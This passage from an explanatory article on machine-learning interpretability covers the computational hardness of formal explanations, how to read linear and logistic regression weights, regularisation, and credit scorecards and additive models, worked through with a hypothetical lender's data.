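|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
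| Is this set a sufficient reason? | P | coNP | P | P | coNP | coNP |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k features? | P | coNP | NP | P | Second level | coNP |
| Is this feature absent from all minimal reasons? | coNP | coNP | coNP | P | Second level | coNP |
| Does changing this feature alone always flip the prediction? | P | P | P | P | P | coNP |
| How often does the prediction stay the same if these features do? | #P | #P | P | P | #P | #P |

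The tree columns cover a slightly wider family of models than ordinary trees, one in which branches can merge. Barceló and colleagues had already shown that finding the smallest local reason is NP-complete even for ordinary trees.

Linear models are easier to explain locally because a computer can rank the features. To explain a yes, it calculates how far the total would drop if each feature alone took its worst value. It then keeps features, largest drop first, until changing the rest could not bring the total below the threshold. At (1, 1, 1) in the first example, the drops are 3 for a, 2 for b and 1 for c, so the computer keeps a and b. This method always finds a smallest reason. It also works in the 20-feature model, where 184,756 reasons tie, so having many reasons does not by itself make the search hard.

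No such ranking works for the whole model, because whether a small weight matters depends on what the other features can add up to. In the first example, c matters because a and b can total exactly 3, but it doesn't matter in the second, where they can total only 0, 4 or 8. Deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a target is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete.

Bassan and colleagues show how to turn any subset-sum problem into the question of whether a feature in a linear model is irrelevant. They use the numbers as weights, add one extra feature with a weight of ½, and set the threshold at T + ¼, where T is the target sum. The extra feature can change the model's output only if some of the numbers add up to exactly T. A fast way to find irrelevant features would therefore solve subset-sum quickly.

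A set of feature values is enough to explain a decision tree's prediction if every leaf still reachable with those values fixed gives the same answer. This is easy to check. Finding the smallest such set is harder, because there may be exponentially many candidates and no ranking to guide the search.

The global search avoids this problem because there is only one minimal set. It starts with every feature and tries to drop each one in turn, in any order. It checks the remaining set by looking for a yes leaf and a no leaf whose paths do not conflict on any feature in that set. A tree with 1,024 leaves has at most 262,144 such pairs.

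For neural networks, checking whether a given set of features is enough to determine the prediction is coNP-complete. Finding the smallest local reason, meaning the smallest set that determines the prediction for one input, adds a search over many sets and moves the problem to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Finding the global reason, which must work for every input, takes only one check per feature, so it is easier, though still hard. Existing software for verifying neural networks can attempt these checks.

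### Does the result survive small weights?

By this measure, finding the minimal global reason is as hard for a linear model as for a neural network. Bassan and colleagues take this as evidence that linear models lack global interpretability, in line with Molnar's doubts about understanding them as a whole. But the hardness for linear models comes from subset-sum, which is hard only when the numbers can be very large. With small whole-number weights, a computer can solve it efficiently by listing the totals the features can reach and updating the list one feature at a time.

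Suppose a model has 40 yes/no features worth between 1 and 10 points each. To check whether one of them ever matters, the computer needs to track at most 391 possible totals through 39 updates, which takes about 15,000 steps. Trying every combination of the other features would take about 550 billion steps.

Barceló and colleagues prove that, for a linear model with small whole-number weights, a computer can quickly count how many instances the model classifies as yes. This also implies that a computer can quickly check whether a feature ever matters, by comparing the count when the feature is 0 with the count when it is 1. Switching on a feature moves every total in the same direction, so if the counts are equal, the feature never changes the classification.

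Whole-number weights alone do not make a linear model's explanations feasible to compute, because the weights may be very large. *USSR is in P/poly* (2023) cites a theorem by Muroga that whole-number weights can reproduce any linear rule on n yes/no features, but its bound on their size grows like (n + 1)!, which is about 3 × 10⁴⁹ for 40 features. A lender could instead round its weights to small numbers and use the rounded model, which might treat a few borderline applicants differently. In *Additive Models Explained* (2025), Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz also note that less precise weights can make some explanations feasible to compute for additive models, a wider family that includes linear ones.

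The hardness also depends on having yes/no features. If features vary continuously, as income and debt can, the total passes through every value between its minimum and maximum. Any feature with a non-zero weight can then change the decision for some input, unless the model gives every input the same answer, so finding the global reason is easy. Bassan, Amir and Katz say that their hardness result for linear models extends to continuous features, but by this argument it does not. In the later paper on additive models, the problem of deciding whether a feature ever matters is also in P for smooth models with continuous features.

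The difficulty of computing a local explanation also depends on which instances are allowed. If any combination of feature values is allowed, a computer can quickly find the smallest change that flips a linear model's prediction. *Hard to Explain* (2024) proves that the problem becomes NP-hard if the changed instance must be one that a second linear model classifies as realistic.

### Fast computation and human understanding

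Complexity classes describe how a computer's work grows as models get larger, so they are a poor guide to how hard a particular small model is to explain. A person can work out the global reason for either three-feature example in a minute or two, even though the general problem is coNP-complete.

A problem can also be easy for a computer but impractical for a person. A computer can quickly compare 262,144 pairs of leaves, but nobody would do it by hand. Even if a computer does the comparison, people get a list of features and still can't survey the tree.

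Barceló and colleagues point out that the ranking of models depends on the question. The smallest reason for a single decision is easier to find for linear models than for trees, but counting the instances that a model classifies as positive is easier for trees. They do not claim that interpretability should be defined by how hard explanations are to compute. The hardness results are probably more informative about people than the fast algorithms are, because if a computer cannot find an exact explanation of a large model, a person is very unlikely to find it by hand.

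### Reasons that allow exceptions

The strict global reason may contain nearly every feature, as Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, acknowledge. They therefore study sets of features that fix the prediction only with a probability of at least δ. For a random instance z, the local condition is

Pr( f(z) = f(x), given that z agrees with x on S ) ≥ δ.

The global condition requires the average of this probability over random instances x to be at least δ.

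If all eight instances are equally likely under the earlier rule "3a + 2b + c is at least 4", two random instances with the same value of a get the same prediction 81% of the time. Matching on both a and b, or on both a and c, raises this to 87.5%. With δ = 0.8, the set {a} is enough, which is more informative than the strict answer of all three features. With δ = 0.85, both {a, b} and {a, c} are minimal, so there is no longer a single global reason. Bassan, Huang and Katz prove that with such a threshold, the number of minimal global reasons can grow exponentially, as it can for local ones.

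Finding a global explanation can still be easier than finding a local one. Adding a feature to the set of fixed features never lowers the probability of agreement on average over all instances, but it can for a single instance. For example, the model outputs "no" for five of the eight instances, including (1, 0, 0). Only one of the four instances with a = 1 gets a "no", so fixing a lowers the probability of agreement for (1, 0, 0) from 62.5% to 25%.

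In the global case, a computer can find a minimal set by dropping features until losing any one more would take the probability below δ. The same search can fail in the local case, because dropping two features together might keep the probability at or above δ even when dropping either one alone would not. For decision trees with independent features, Bassan, Huang and Katz show that finding a minimal global set takes polynomial time, while the local version is NP-hard.

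They also get a fast global algorithm for neural networks and tree ensembles, but only by replacing the space of all instances with a fixed sample of data. This can make the guarantee very weak. Among the lender's eight past borrowers, only A and D have the same debt, and both repaid. Debt alone is therefore a global sufficient reason on the sample, even with δ = 1, for any model that fits these records, including the rule "income greater than debt", which uses both features. The guarantee is much more informative if many instances in the sample share the same feature values.

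### Conditions that every approval meets

Calautti, Malizia and Molinaro (2025), in *On the Complexity of Global Necessary Reasons to Explain Classification*, study a global explanation that does show something about how features act. A global necessary reason for a class is a condition that every instance in the class satisfies:

if f(x) = yes, then x satisfies the condition.

For example, the model is biased if being male is a necessary reason for getting a loan. A condition can combine several requirements. Each one requires a feature to have a certain value, or two features to be equal or different.

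For the rule "3a + 2b + c is at least 4", a = 1 is a necessary reason for a yes, because b and c can contribute at most 3 points. This is quick to test for any linear model: set a to 0, give every other feature the value that makes the total highest, and check whether the total reaches the threshold. The test needs only the highest total, so the subset-sum problem does not arise. It is also fast for trees, but coNP-complete for neural networks. Only some kinds of global explanation are therefore hard to compute for linear models.

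Calautti and colleagues use "necessary" differently from Bassan, Amir and Katz, who call a feature globally necessary if changing it flips the prediction in every instance. No feature in this example meets that standard, since the prediction is still no after a is changed at (0, 0, 0).

Necessary reasons can leave out a lot. The condition a = 1 omits the model's other requirement, b or c. For the rule "4a + 4b + c is at least 4", which gives a yes when a or b is 1, the only necessary reason is an empty condition that every instance meets. Calautti and colleagues deliberately left "or" out of their conditions. If they had allowed it, a condition could describe any model exactly by listing every instance that gets a yes, but the list could be exponentially long.

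### How long an accurate explanation must be

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, considers the length of an explanation rather than the time needed to find it. Here an explanation is a function g that imitates the model f, and its length is the number of bits in the shortest program that computes g. For a limit of k bits, the global error is

the smallest value, over all g of at most k bits, of the largest gap between f(x) and g(x) for any x.

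The local error at an input x₀ is the same quantity, except that it counts only inputs within a chosen neighbourhood of x₀.

Rao proves that the average local error is never greater than the global error. This holds because the best global explanation can also be used in every neighbourhood, and an explanation fitted to a single neighbourhood may have a lower error there. The result is a quantitative version of the claim that global transparency implies local transparency. Rao also proves that any explanation much shorter than the model's shortest program must differ from the model on some input, which makes Rudin's objection to simplified explanations precise.

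The bounds on explanation length suggest a much larger gap. Suppose a model has d numerical features, each between 0 and 1, and its output changes by at most L per unit of distance. Rao shows that a global explanation with an error of at most δ needs no more than about (L/δ)ᵈ × log(L/δ) bits. If L/δ is 10, then (L/δ)ᵈ is 100 with two features and 10²⁰ with twenty. For a local explanation covering a neighbourhood of radius r, Rao gives a bound of about log(Lr/δ) bits, which does not grow exponentially with the number of features.

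The global bound covers very complicated models. A linear model with 20 features is its own exact explanation and needs only 20 weights and a constant, so the bound's exponential growth does not apply to it.

The proof of the local bound is convincing only for neighbourhoods with a radius of at most δ/L. For larger neighbourhoods, the proof divides the space into small cells and assumes that a short program can return the right value for each cell, but it does not count the bits needed to store those values. In a small enough neighbourhood, the output changes so little that a single number is an adequate explanation by Rao's definition. The lender could tell X that applicants very similar to X all score about 0.7. This explanation would be short and accurate, but it would not tell X how income and debt produced that score.

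## Logistic regression and other linear classifiers

A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total, called the score, with a threshold. On the lender's data, the weights could be 1 for income and −1 for debt:

score = income − debt.

The model predicts repayment if the score is above 0, which is equivalent to the earlier rule "income greater than debt". X, with an income of 6 and a debt of 4, scores 2, so the lender approves the loan. The eight past borrowers' scores range from 6 for A down to −3 for F. Most linear models also add a constant to the score, but here the constant is 0.

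Logistic regression converts the score s into a probability with the logistic function:

probability of repayment = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ).

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and X's score of 2 gives 0.88. The usual probability threshold of 0.5 is therefore the same as a score threshold of 0. A cautious lender could instead require a probability of 0.8, which corresponds to a score of about 1.39. Other linear classifiers, such as the linear support vector machine, use the same weighted sum but choose the weights differently in training.

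Doubling both weights would leave every decision unchanged but raise X's probability to 0.98. The eight borrowers' records don't determine which probability is right. Because a straight line separates repayers from defaulters perfectly, increasing the weights always improves the fit slightly, so training never reaches a best solution. Most software prevents this by adding a penalty on large weights.

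### Contributions to one score

X's income contributes +6 to the score and the debt contributes −4. These numbers compare X with someone who has no income and no debt, which is an odd person to compare a loan applicant with. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, measure contributions from the average instead, as weight × (value − average value). The choice of baseline can change the sign of a contribution:

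| X compared with | Baseline score | Income contributes | Debt contributes | X's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No income, no debt | 0 | +6 | −4 | 2 |
| Average of all eight borrowers | 1.125 | +0.75 | +0.125 | 2 |
| Average of the four who repaid | 4 | −0.25 | −1.75 | 2 |

X's debt counts against the application in the first row, slightly for it in the second and against it again in the third. All three rows are exact, so an explanation of a linear model's prediction needs to state its baseline. A refused applicant would probably learn most from a comparison with people whose loans the lender approved.

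Chen and colleagues also consider a method that shares credit for a prediction among correlated features. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. The method gave some credit to body mass index, which the model did not use, because it correlates with features the model did use. This can be informative about the data, but it doesn't explain how the model reached its prediction.

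For loan applicants, Chen and colleagues recommend the simpler contributions. They trained a logistic regression on loans from the site LendingClub, ranked each applicant's features by contribution and set the top ones to their average values, one at a time. The predicted odds of default fell much faster with the simple ranking than with the ranking that shared credit. This result was almost guaranteed, because setting a feature to its average in a linear model changes the score by exactly that feature's simple contribution.

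The weights also show how far X is from a refusal. X has a score of 2, and the weights are 1 for income and −1 for debt, so the lender would refuse X if the debt rose by 2 or the income fell by 2.

### One set of weights for every applicant

The same two weights apply to every applicant. An extra point of income always offsets one extra point of debt, and the boundary between approval and refusal is the straight line where income equals debt. With three features the boundary would be a plane, and with more it would be the higher-dimensional equivalent. An auditor can use the formula to find decisions that the lender may not have intended. For example, the model approves an applicant with an income of 1 and no debt, although none of the eight borrowers has those values.

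In logistic regression, a weight has a constant effect on the odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. UCLA's *How do I interpret odds ratios in logistic regression?* starts with a probability of 0.8, which means odds of 4. The score is the natural logarithm of the odds. Adding one point of income adds 1 to the score, which multiplies every applicant's odds of repayment by an odds ratio of e, or about 2.7.

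The effect on the probability depends on its starting value. One more point of income would raise X's probability from 0.88 to 0.95, but borrower G's from 0.27 to 0.50. G's probability less than doubles, although an odds ratio of 2.7 is easily misread as making the probability 2.7 times as high.

*Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* tested whether skilled people can make this conversion. In the study, 36 AI researchers and practitioners at JPMorgan saw the weights of small logistic models and had to predict how the output would change when one feature changed. They were usually right about the direction, which follows from the sign of the weight. When asked about the size of the change, they most often chose "don't know", and few of their answers were correct. The test was rather harsh, because the participants weren't told what kind of model it was and had to guess the formula from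 a few practice examples.

The paper's remedy is to replace the logistic curve with a straight ramp that stops at 0 and 1:

probability = 0.5 + score / 5.2.

With the ramp, each point of income adds about 19 percentage points until the probability reaches 1. X still gets 0.88, and no decision at the 0.5 threshold changes. The participants' success rate on the size question was 23 to 50 percentage points higher with the ramp (95% confidence interval). The drawback is false certainty at the extremes. Four of the lender's eight borrowers would get a probability of exactly 0 or 1, and on LendingClub data about 80% of applicants did with some of the models.

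### Which weight is largest?

The lender's two weights are equal in size, but their sizes depend on the units. If the lender recorded income on a scale from 0 to 100, income's weight would fall to 0.1 and every prediction would stay the same. A common correction is to multiply each weight by the feature's standard deviation, a measure of how widely its values vary. Among the eight borrowers, the standard deviation is 1.98 for income and 2.42 for debt, so debt ranks first after the correction.

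scikit-learn's *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models*, part of the documentation of a widely used software library, shows a larger reversal. Its linear model predicts American wages in 1985. Judging by the raw weights, union membership matters most. After the correction, the leading features are age, experience and education, which vary over many years while union membership is only 0 or 1.

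The same page also shows that, as with log-odds, the units of a weight are easy to forget even when the arithmetic is simple. It describes the weight of 0.0547 on education as about five cents an hour for each extra year. But the model was trained on the base-10 logarithm of the wage, so each extra year raises the predicted wage by about 13%.

### Are the weights the whole model?

On one view, a linear model small enough to read is globally transparent, because its weights, constant and threshold determine every decision. Molnar objected in *Scope of Interpretability* that a weight makes sense only alongside the others. Each weight gives the effect of changing one feature while the other features stay the same, but in real data they often change too.

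The lender's data hide this problem, because income and debt have a correlation of about −0.01, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. It is realistic to imagine two applicants with equal debts and different incomes. Now suppose the lender records income twice, once from the application form (income1) and once from the payroll (income2), and the two figures always agree. These two scores then give identical predictions for every real applicant:

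income1 − debt

3 income1 − 2 income2 − debt

The second formula seems to penalise people for the income on their payroll. It gives X contributions of +18, −12 and −4, while the first gives +6, 0 and −4. Any pair of income weights that adds up to 1 would fit the records equally well, so the records can't determine which pair training should choose.

The formulas do differ for applicants whose two income figures disagree. Someone with an income1 of 5, an income2 of 6 and a debt of 4 scores 1 on the first and −1 on the second. The second formula is a strange rule, but it correctly describes how the classifier treats its inputs. The weights are therefore enough for global transparency, but they don't show how each feature relates to repayment, and it would be a mistake for the lender to conclude that income on the payroll makes people less likely to repay. Adding the contributions of the two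 income features avoids this confusion for X, since both formulas then give +6 for income.

A weight can also change sign when a feature joins the model, as the weight on vaccination does in Lipton's flu example from *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. Some invented numbers show how this can happen:

| Group | Vaccinated | Caught flu | Unvaccinated | Caught flu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older people | 800 | 10% | 200 | 20% |
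| Younger people | 200 | 1% | 800 | 2% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 8.2% | 1,000 | 5.6% |

In each age group, vaccinated people caught flu half as often as unvaccinated people. But older people were more likely both to be vaccinated and to catch flu, so flu was more common among vaccinated people overall. A logistic regression with vaccination as its only feature would give it a positive weight, and adding age would make that weight negative. Both weights accurately reflect how their models calculate, but the first model uses vaccination partly as a sign of age.

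In logistic regression, adding or removing one feature can change the weight on another, even if the two are uncorrelated. Suppose a steady job adds 2 to the score, a guarantor adds 4, the constant is −3, and half of the applicants have a guarantor whether or not they have a steady job. If the lender dropped the guarantor feature and retrained the model on many such applicants, the weight on a steady job would fall from 2 to about 0.9. Two lenders could therefore publish different odds ratios for the same feature without disagreeing about any applicant's true chances.

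A linear classifier can give a large weight to a feature that predicts nothing by itself. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) describes a simple case where one feature is a useful signal plus a disturbance, and a second is the disturbance alone. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the weights are 1 and −1. In lending, the first feature could be this year's income including a one-off bonus, and the second the bonus. The bonus may have no relation to repayment, yet it gets as large a weight as income. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. *cc-Shapley* (2026) traces this observation about linear weights to 2014 work, and notes that researchers extended it in 2025 to additive models, which replace each weight with a curve.

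### Near-duplicates and unstable weights

Exact duplicates are easy to spot and delete, but features that nearly agree are common. *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* (Sharma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analyses what happens to such features in models that predict numbers. Logistic regression uses the same weighted sum and has the same difficulty with correlated features.

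Take two features scaled to the same spread, with a correlation of r between them and correlations of c₁ and c₂ with the outcome. The best weight for the first is

w₁ = (c₁ − r c₂) / (1 − r²),

and swapping c₁ and c₂ gives the second. If c₁ is 0.60, c₂ is 0.55 and r is 0, the weights are 0.60 and 0.55. If r is 0.98, they become 1.54 and −0.96, although both features still rise with the outcome. The two features now differ so little that the model needs large opposite weights to make any use of the difference. A slightly different sample can shift c₁ and c₂ enough to reverse the signs.

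A standard remedy is ridge regression, which adds a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. For the same two features, a stronger penalty gives these weights:

| Penalty strength | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Correlation of prediction with outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.54 | −0.96 | 0.63 |
| 0.01 | 1.12 | −0.54 | 0.62 |
| 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.58 |

The predictions get only slightly worse, while the second feature's weight goes from strongly negative to almost as large as the first's. Ridge makes the weights vary less from sample to sample, but someone still has to choose the penalty, and that choice changes how each feature seems to affect the prediction.

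Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. One of their models predicts the temperature at which a material becomes superconducting from 81 features of its chemical elements. Across 500 resamples of 810 materials each, many weights varied by as much as their average size. With 20 times as many materials, the weights became stable, and the model was about as accurate on new materials as on the ones it had trained on. But the mean and the geometric mean of the atomic masses, which are almost the same quantity, still had weights of opposite sign.

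They regard this as physically inconsistent because similar features should have similar weights, but that may be too strong. The gap between a mean and a geometric mean grows when a material combines light and heavy elements, so the opposite signs could reflect a real property. A reader would notice this only by considering the two weights together.

The wage model has the same problem with age and experience. The scikit-learn developers retrained it on 25 different subsets of the data, and the weights on age and experience had opposite signs each time. If age rises while experience and education stay fixed, a person gets a year older without another year of work or study, and the survey provides little evidence about such people. When the developers removed age, the weight on experience varied much less.

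### Many features and sparse fitting

Even stable weights are hard to understand when there are many of them. In experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, seeing just eight weights did not help people predict the model's output, and commercial models can have hundreds.

A single prediction may still be practical to explain. A spam filter could have weights for 20,000 words, but a message with 30 different words uses only 30 of them. This assumes a baseline of zero; if contributions are measured from the average message, every absent word contributes too. If all the features are active, the lender can report the largest few contributions and the total of the rest, such as −4.0 from missed payments, +3.1 from income and +0.2 from the other 298 features together. This is exact, though a small total can hide large contributions that cancel out. Bassan and colleagues proved a similar contrast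 in computational difficulty, with sufficient reasons in linear models easy to find for one prediction but coNP-complete to find for the whole model.

Sparse fitting reduces the number of weights. The best-known method, the lasso, adds a penalty on the sum of the weights' sizes, ignoring their signs. Every unit of weight costs the same, so a feature gets a non-zero weight only if it reduces the error by more than that cost. Ridge charges almost nothing for a very small weight, so it shrinks weights without removing them. The duplicated income shows the difference:

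| Weights on income1 and income2 | Lasso penalty | Ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and −2 | 5 | 13 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Both methods rule out the confusing first row. Ridge favors splitting the weight equally, while the lasso gives the last two rows the same penalty. If the two features differ slightly, the lasso tends to keep whichever predicts a little better in the sample. A lasso model with 300 available features may use only ten, which makes it much easier to survey and shortens the explanation of each prediction.

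A weight of zero in a lasso model is easy to misread. It means that the model ignores the feature, but the feature may still be related to the outcome. In the wage data, the lasso dropped either age or experience, and according to scikit-learn this choice is unstable. Chen and colleagues tested how such choices affect feature rankings, using real measurements of 1,000 genes and an artificial outcome that depended on 40 of them. Ranking genes by their contributions in a lasso model recovered fewer of the 40 than ranking them by their contributions in an elastic net, which combines the lasso and ridge penalties and spreads weight across correlated features. However, spreading the weight also leaves more features in the model for a reader to examine.

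Scaling also matters more when a model is fitted with a penalty on its weights. Without a penalty, changing a feature's units changes its weight but not the model's predictions. A penalty falls more or less heavily on a feature depending on its units, so changing them changes the model itself. *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression* (Larsson and Wallin, 2025) shows that the weight on a yes/no feature then depends on how common a yes is, and that the scaling method affects this dependence. A lender could therefore give a rare feature, such as a past bankruptcy, a smaller or larger weight just by choosing a different standard scaling method.

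Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025), in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, measured how much rankings of features change when a model trains on a different random part of the data. They repeated this 100 times for each method, including the lasso, ridge and linear support vector machines, on each dataset. The rankings were less stable than the predictions, and more accurate models did not have more stable rankings. Linear models were not always the most stable. On one DNA dataset, a ranking from a random forest, which combines many decision trees, scored above 0.9 for stability on a scale from 0 to 1, while every other method scored below 0.3.

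A stable ranking can still be wrong, since a suppressor can rank high in every sample. An unstable ranking also doesn't make a particular model opaque. The model that scored X has one set of weights, and the contributions of +6 and −4 describe exactly how it reached its score. But if the lender retrains the model every few months on correlated features, X could reapply with the same income and debt, get the same decision and receive a different explanation.

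## Credit scorecards and additive models

In lending, refused applicants need local transparency and a bank's validators need global transparency. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that people cannot challenge a decision without knowing why it went against them. Many lenders have tried to serve both groups with a points scorecard, which is simple enough to add up by hand.

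A scorecard divides each feature into bands and gives points for each band. The hypothetical lender could use this one:

| Income | Points | Debt | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 0 | 0–2 | 40 |
| 4–6 | 20 | 3–5 | 25 |
| 7–10 | 30 | 6–10 | 0 |

The lender adds the two entries and approves anyone with at least 45 points. Applicant X, with an income of 6 and a debt of 4, gets 20 + 25 = 45 and only just passes. The card also separates the past borrowers who repaid from those who defaulted:

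| Borrower | Income points | Debt points | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 40 | 70 | Approve |
| B | 30 | 25 | 55 | Approve |
| C | 20 | 40 | 60 | Approve |
| D | 20 | 40 | 60 | Approve |
| E | 20 | 0 | 20 | Refuse |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | Refuse |
| G | 0 | 25 | 25 | Refuse |
| H | 30 | 0 | 30 | Refuse |

X can check the decision with one addition and see what would have reversed it. An income of 3 would have meant 25 points, and a debt of 6 would have meant 20. An income of 5 or a debt of 5 would have made no difference, because each is in the same band as X's actual value.

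The points usually come from a logistic regression. The lender replaces each feature with a set of yes/no features, one for each band, and trains the model on those. It then multiplies the weights by a constant and rounds the results. If the lender wants 20 points to double the odds of repayment, the constant is 20 / ln 2, or about 28.9, so a weight of 0.69 becomes 20 points and a weight of 1.39 becomes 40. Eight borrowers are far too few to estimate these weights, so the points on this card are illustrative.

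### Reasons for refusing G and H

When a lender uses a scorecard to refuse an applicant, it reports the features on which the applicant lost the most points, which the industry calls reason codes. As with a linear model's contributions, the result depends on the baseline. Two obvious choices are each feature's maximum, which is 30 points for income and 40 for debt, and its average, which among the eight borrowers is 18.75 for income and 21.25 for debt.

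| Borrower | Income against maximum | Debt against maximum | Income against average | Debt against average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | −30 | −15 | −18.75 | +3.75 |
| H | 0 | −40 | +11.25 | −21.25 |

Debt is the only reason for refusing H under either method. The reasons for refusing G are income and then debt when points are measured from the maximum, but only income when they are measured from the average, because G's debt earned more points than the average borrower's.

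The average gives G better information. If G paid off the whole debt, the total would rise only to 40 and the lender would still refuse. If G's income rose to 4, the total would be 45 and the lender would approve. A letter that listed debt as a reason might persuade G to spend money paying it off, which could not have changed the decision.

However, the average works well here partly by luck, because it depends on who else applies. If more people with little debt applied and the average for debt rose to 30 points, debt would become G's second reason, even though neither G's finances nor the scorecard had changed.

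A sufficient reason, meaning a set of features whose values determine the decision, depends only on the card. For G it is income alone. But it can leave out something the applicant needs to know. F scored 0 on both features, and either score guarantees a refusal, so the shortest sufficient reason includes only one of them. If F raised only that score and reapplied, the lender would refuse again. A counterfactual would be more useful to F: an income of 4 and a debt of 5 would have been enough.

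### One curve per feature

The card is an additive model, which means that its score is a sum of functions that each use one feature:

score = f₁(income) + f₂(debt).

Statisticians call the wider family generalized additive models. A linear model is the special case in which each feature's function is a straight line. Scorecards use step functions. Other additive models use splines, which are smooth curves made of polynomial pieces, or train a small neural network for each feature. Explainable boosting machines build each function by adding up many small decision trees.

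An auditor can read an additive model globally by looking at one curve at a time. The income curve on the lender's card rises by 20 points at an income of 4 and by another 10 at 7, whatever the applicant's debt. A card with 20 features of five bands each would cover about 95 trillion kinds of applicant with only 100 entries. Each decision would use 20 of those entries, and an auditor could check all 100 for anything odd, such as a band of high incomes that earns fewer points than the band below it.

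In practice, people may find this harder than it sounds, as they did with the curves in Kruschel and colleagues' bicycle-rental study. With a classifier there is a further difficulty, because the curves show how a feature changes the score and not how it changes the decision. To see the decisions, one has to combine the curves:

| | Debt 0–2 | Debt 3–5 | Debt 6–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income 0–3 | 40 | 25 | 0 |
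| Income 4–6 | 60 | 45 | 20 |
| Income 7–10 | 70 | 55 | 30 |

The lender approves exactly the applicants with an income of at least 4 and a debt of at most 5, so the card makes the same decisions as the two-condition rule from earlier sections. The extra 10 points for an income of 7 or more never change a decision, and neither do the extra 15 for a debt of 2 or less. They would matter if the lender raised the pass mark to 50 or used the score to set interest rates. It is easy to miss that these points don't affect decisions when looking at the two curves separately, and with 20 features the combined table would be too large to print.

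### Adding pairwise interactions

Many additive models also include functions of two features, called pairwise interactions, which can improve accuracy when the effect of one feature depends on the other. Suppose the lender deducts 10 points from anyone with an income of 4–6 and a debt of 3–5. None of the eight borrowers is in that group, so the card still fits their records, but X's total falls to 35 and the lender refuses the loan.

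X's income and debt each earned more points than average, so neither is a reason by itself. If the lender has to name single features, it must first decide how to divide the deduction between them:

| Who bears the 10 points | Income against average | Debt against average | Reasons given to X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | −8.75 | +3.75 | Income |
| Debt | +1.25 | −6.25 | Debt |
| Half each | −3.75 | −1.25 | Income, then debt |

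All three rows add up to the same score. The combination of a middling income and middling debt would be a more accurate reason to give X, though it is harder to fit into a list of reason codes.

Interactions also make the curves less reliable as a global description. Moving from an income of 3 to an income of 4 adds 20 points for most applicants, but only 10 for those with a debt of 3–5. The curves are also no longer unique. The lender could raise the entry for incomes of 4–6 from 20 to 30 and deduct another 10 points from everyone in that band through the interaction. Every score would stay the same, but the income curve would look flat above 4. Developers can prevent this by requiring the entries in each row and column of the interaction table to average zero, but readers need to know that they did so. The number of possible interactions also grows quickly with the number of features.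 Twenty features have 190 pairs, and with five bands per feature, their tables would have 4,750 entries.

### When explanations are cheap to compute

In *Additive Models Explained*, Bassan and colleagues prove how hard it is to compute several kinds of explanation for models without interactions. The difficulty depends on the type of curve and on whether features have a few fixed values, like the bands on a scorecard, or vary continuously. In the table below, P means that a fast method exists, and the other entries are the hardness classes from the section on computation.

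| Question | Banded features, any curve | Continuous features, splines | Continuous features, networks or boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest set of features that fixes this decision? | P | P | coNP-hard |
| What is the smallest set of features whose change can reverse it? | P | P | NP-complete |
| Does this feature never affect any decision? | coNP-complete | P | coNP-complete |
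| What are the Shapley values of the score? | P | P | #P-complete |
| What are the Shapley values of the decision? | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The main step in answering the questions in the first two rows is finding the highest and lowest points of each curve. A computer can read these off a scorecard or calculate them for a spline. It can then rank the features by how far each could move the score, as it does for a linear model. Bassan and colleagues note that their fast methods take time proportional to the size of the model, so they should be practical even for large scorecards.

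The extremes are hard to find when the curve is a neural network, because even a fairly small network can produce a curve with a very large number of peaks. The paper classes boosted trees as equally hard, but trees that only compare the feature with thresholds cannot be, unless P = NP. Their curve is flat between neighbouring thresholds, so a computer can find its highest point by trying one value in each gap. Developers of boosted additive models also often sort features into bands before training, which puts the model in the easiest column.

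The last two rows concern Shapley values, which divide a result among the features. To calculate them, one reveals an applicant's features one at a time, records how much each changes the expected result, and averages these changes over every possible order. For the score of an additive model with independent features, the order makes no difference, and each feature's Shapley value is the applicant's points for that feature minus the average points for it. Measuring reasons from the average therefore gives the score's Shapley values. For X under the original card, these are +1.25 for income and +3.75 for debt, which raise the total from the average of 40 to 45.

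The order in which features are revealed does matter for the decision itself. If income and debt are independent and each is distributed as it is among the eight borrowers, 47% of applicants pass. Revealing X's debt first raises the chance of approval from 47% to 75%, but revealing it after X's income raises it from 63% to 100%. Debt's contribution is the average of the two increases, about 33 percentage points, and income's is the other 20. Two features have only two possible orders, but 20 features have more than 10¹⁸.

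Rounding the points makes exact explanation manageable for models with banded features. It also makes it easy to check whether a feature ever matters, as it is in linear models with small whole-number weights. A traditional scorecard has few bands and round numbers, so it is among the easiest models to explain exactly.

Additive structure helps most when the features are banded. Finding the smallest set of features that fixes a decision is in P for an additive model made of neural networks, but much harder for an ordinary neural network. With continuous features, the paper finds a clear advantage only for this task. It leaves interactions between features to future work. The ranking method would not carry over directly, because if income and debt interact, how much income can move the score depends on debt.

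### Explanations owed to one applicant

Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons. A lender cannot simply reply that the applicant "failed to achieve a qualifying score", according to the regulation as quoted in a post on the banking site BankersOnline. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes the official interpretation.

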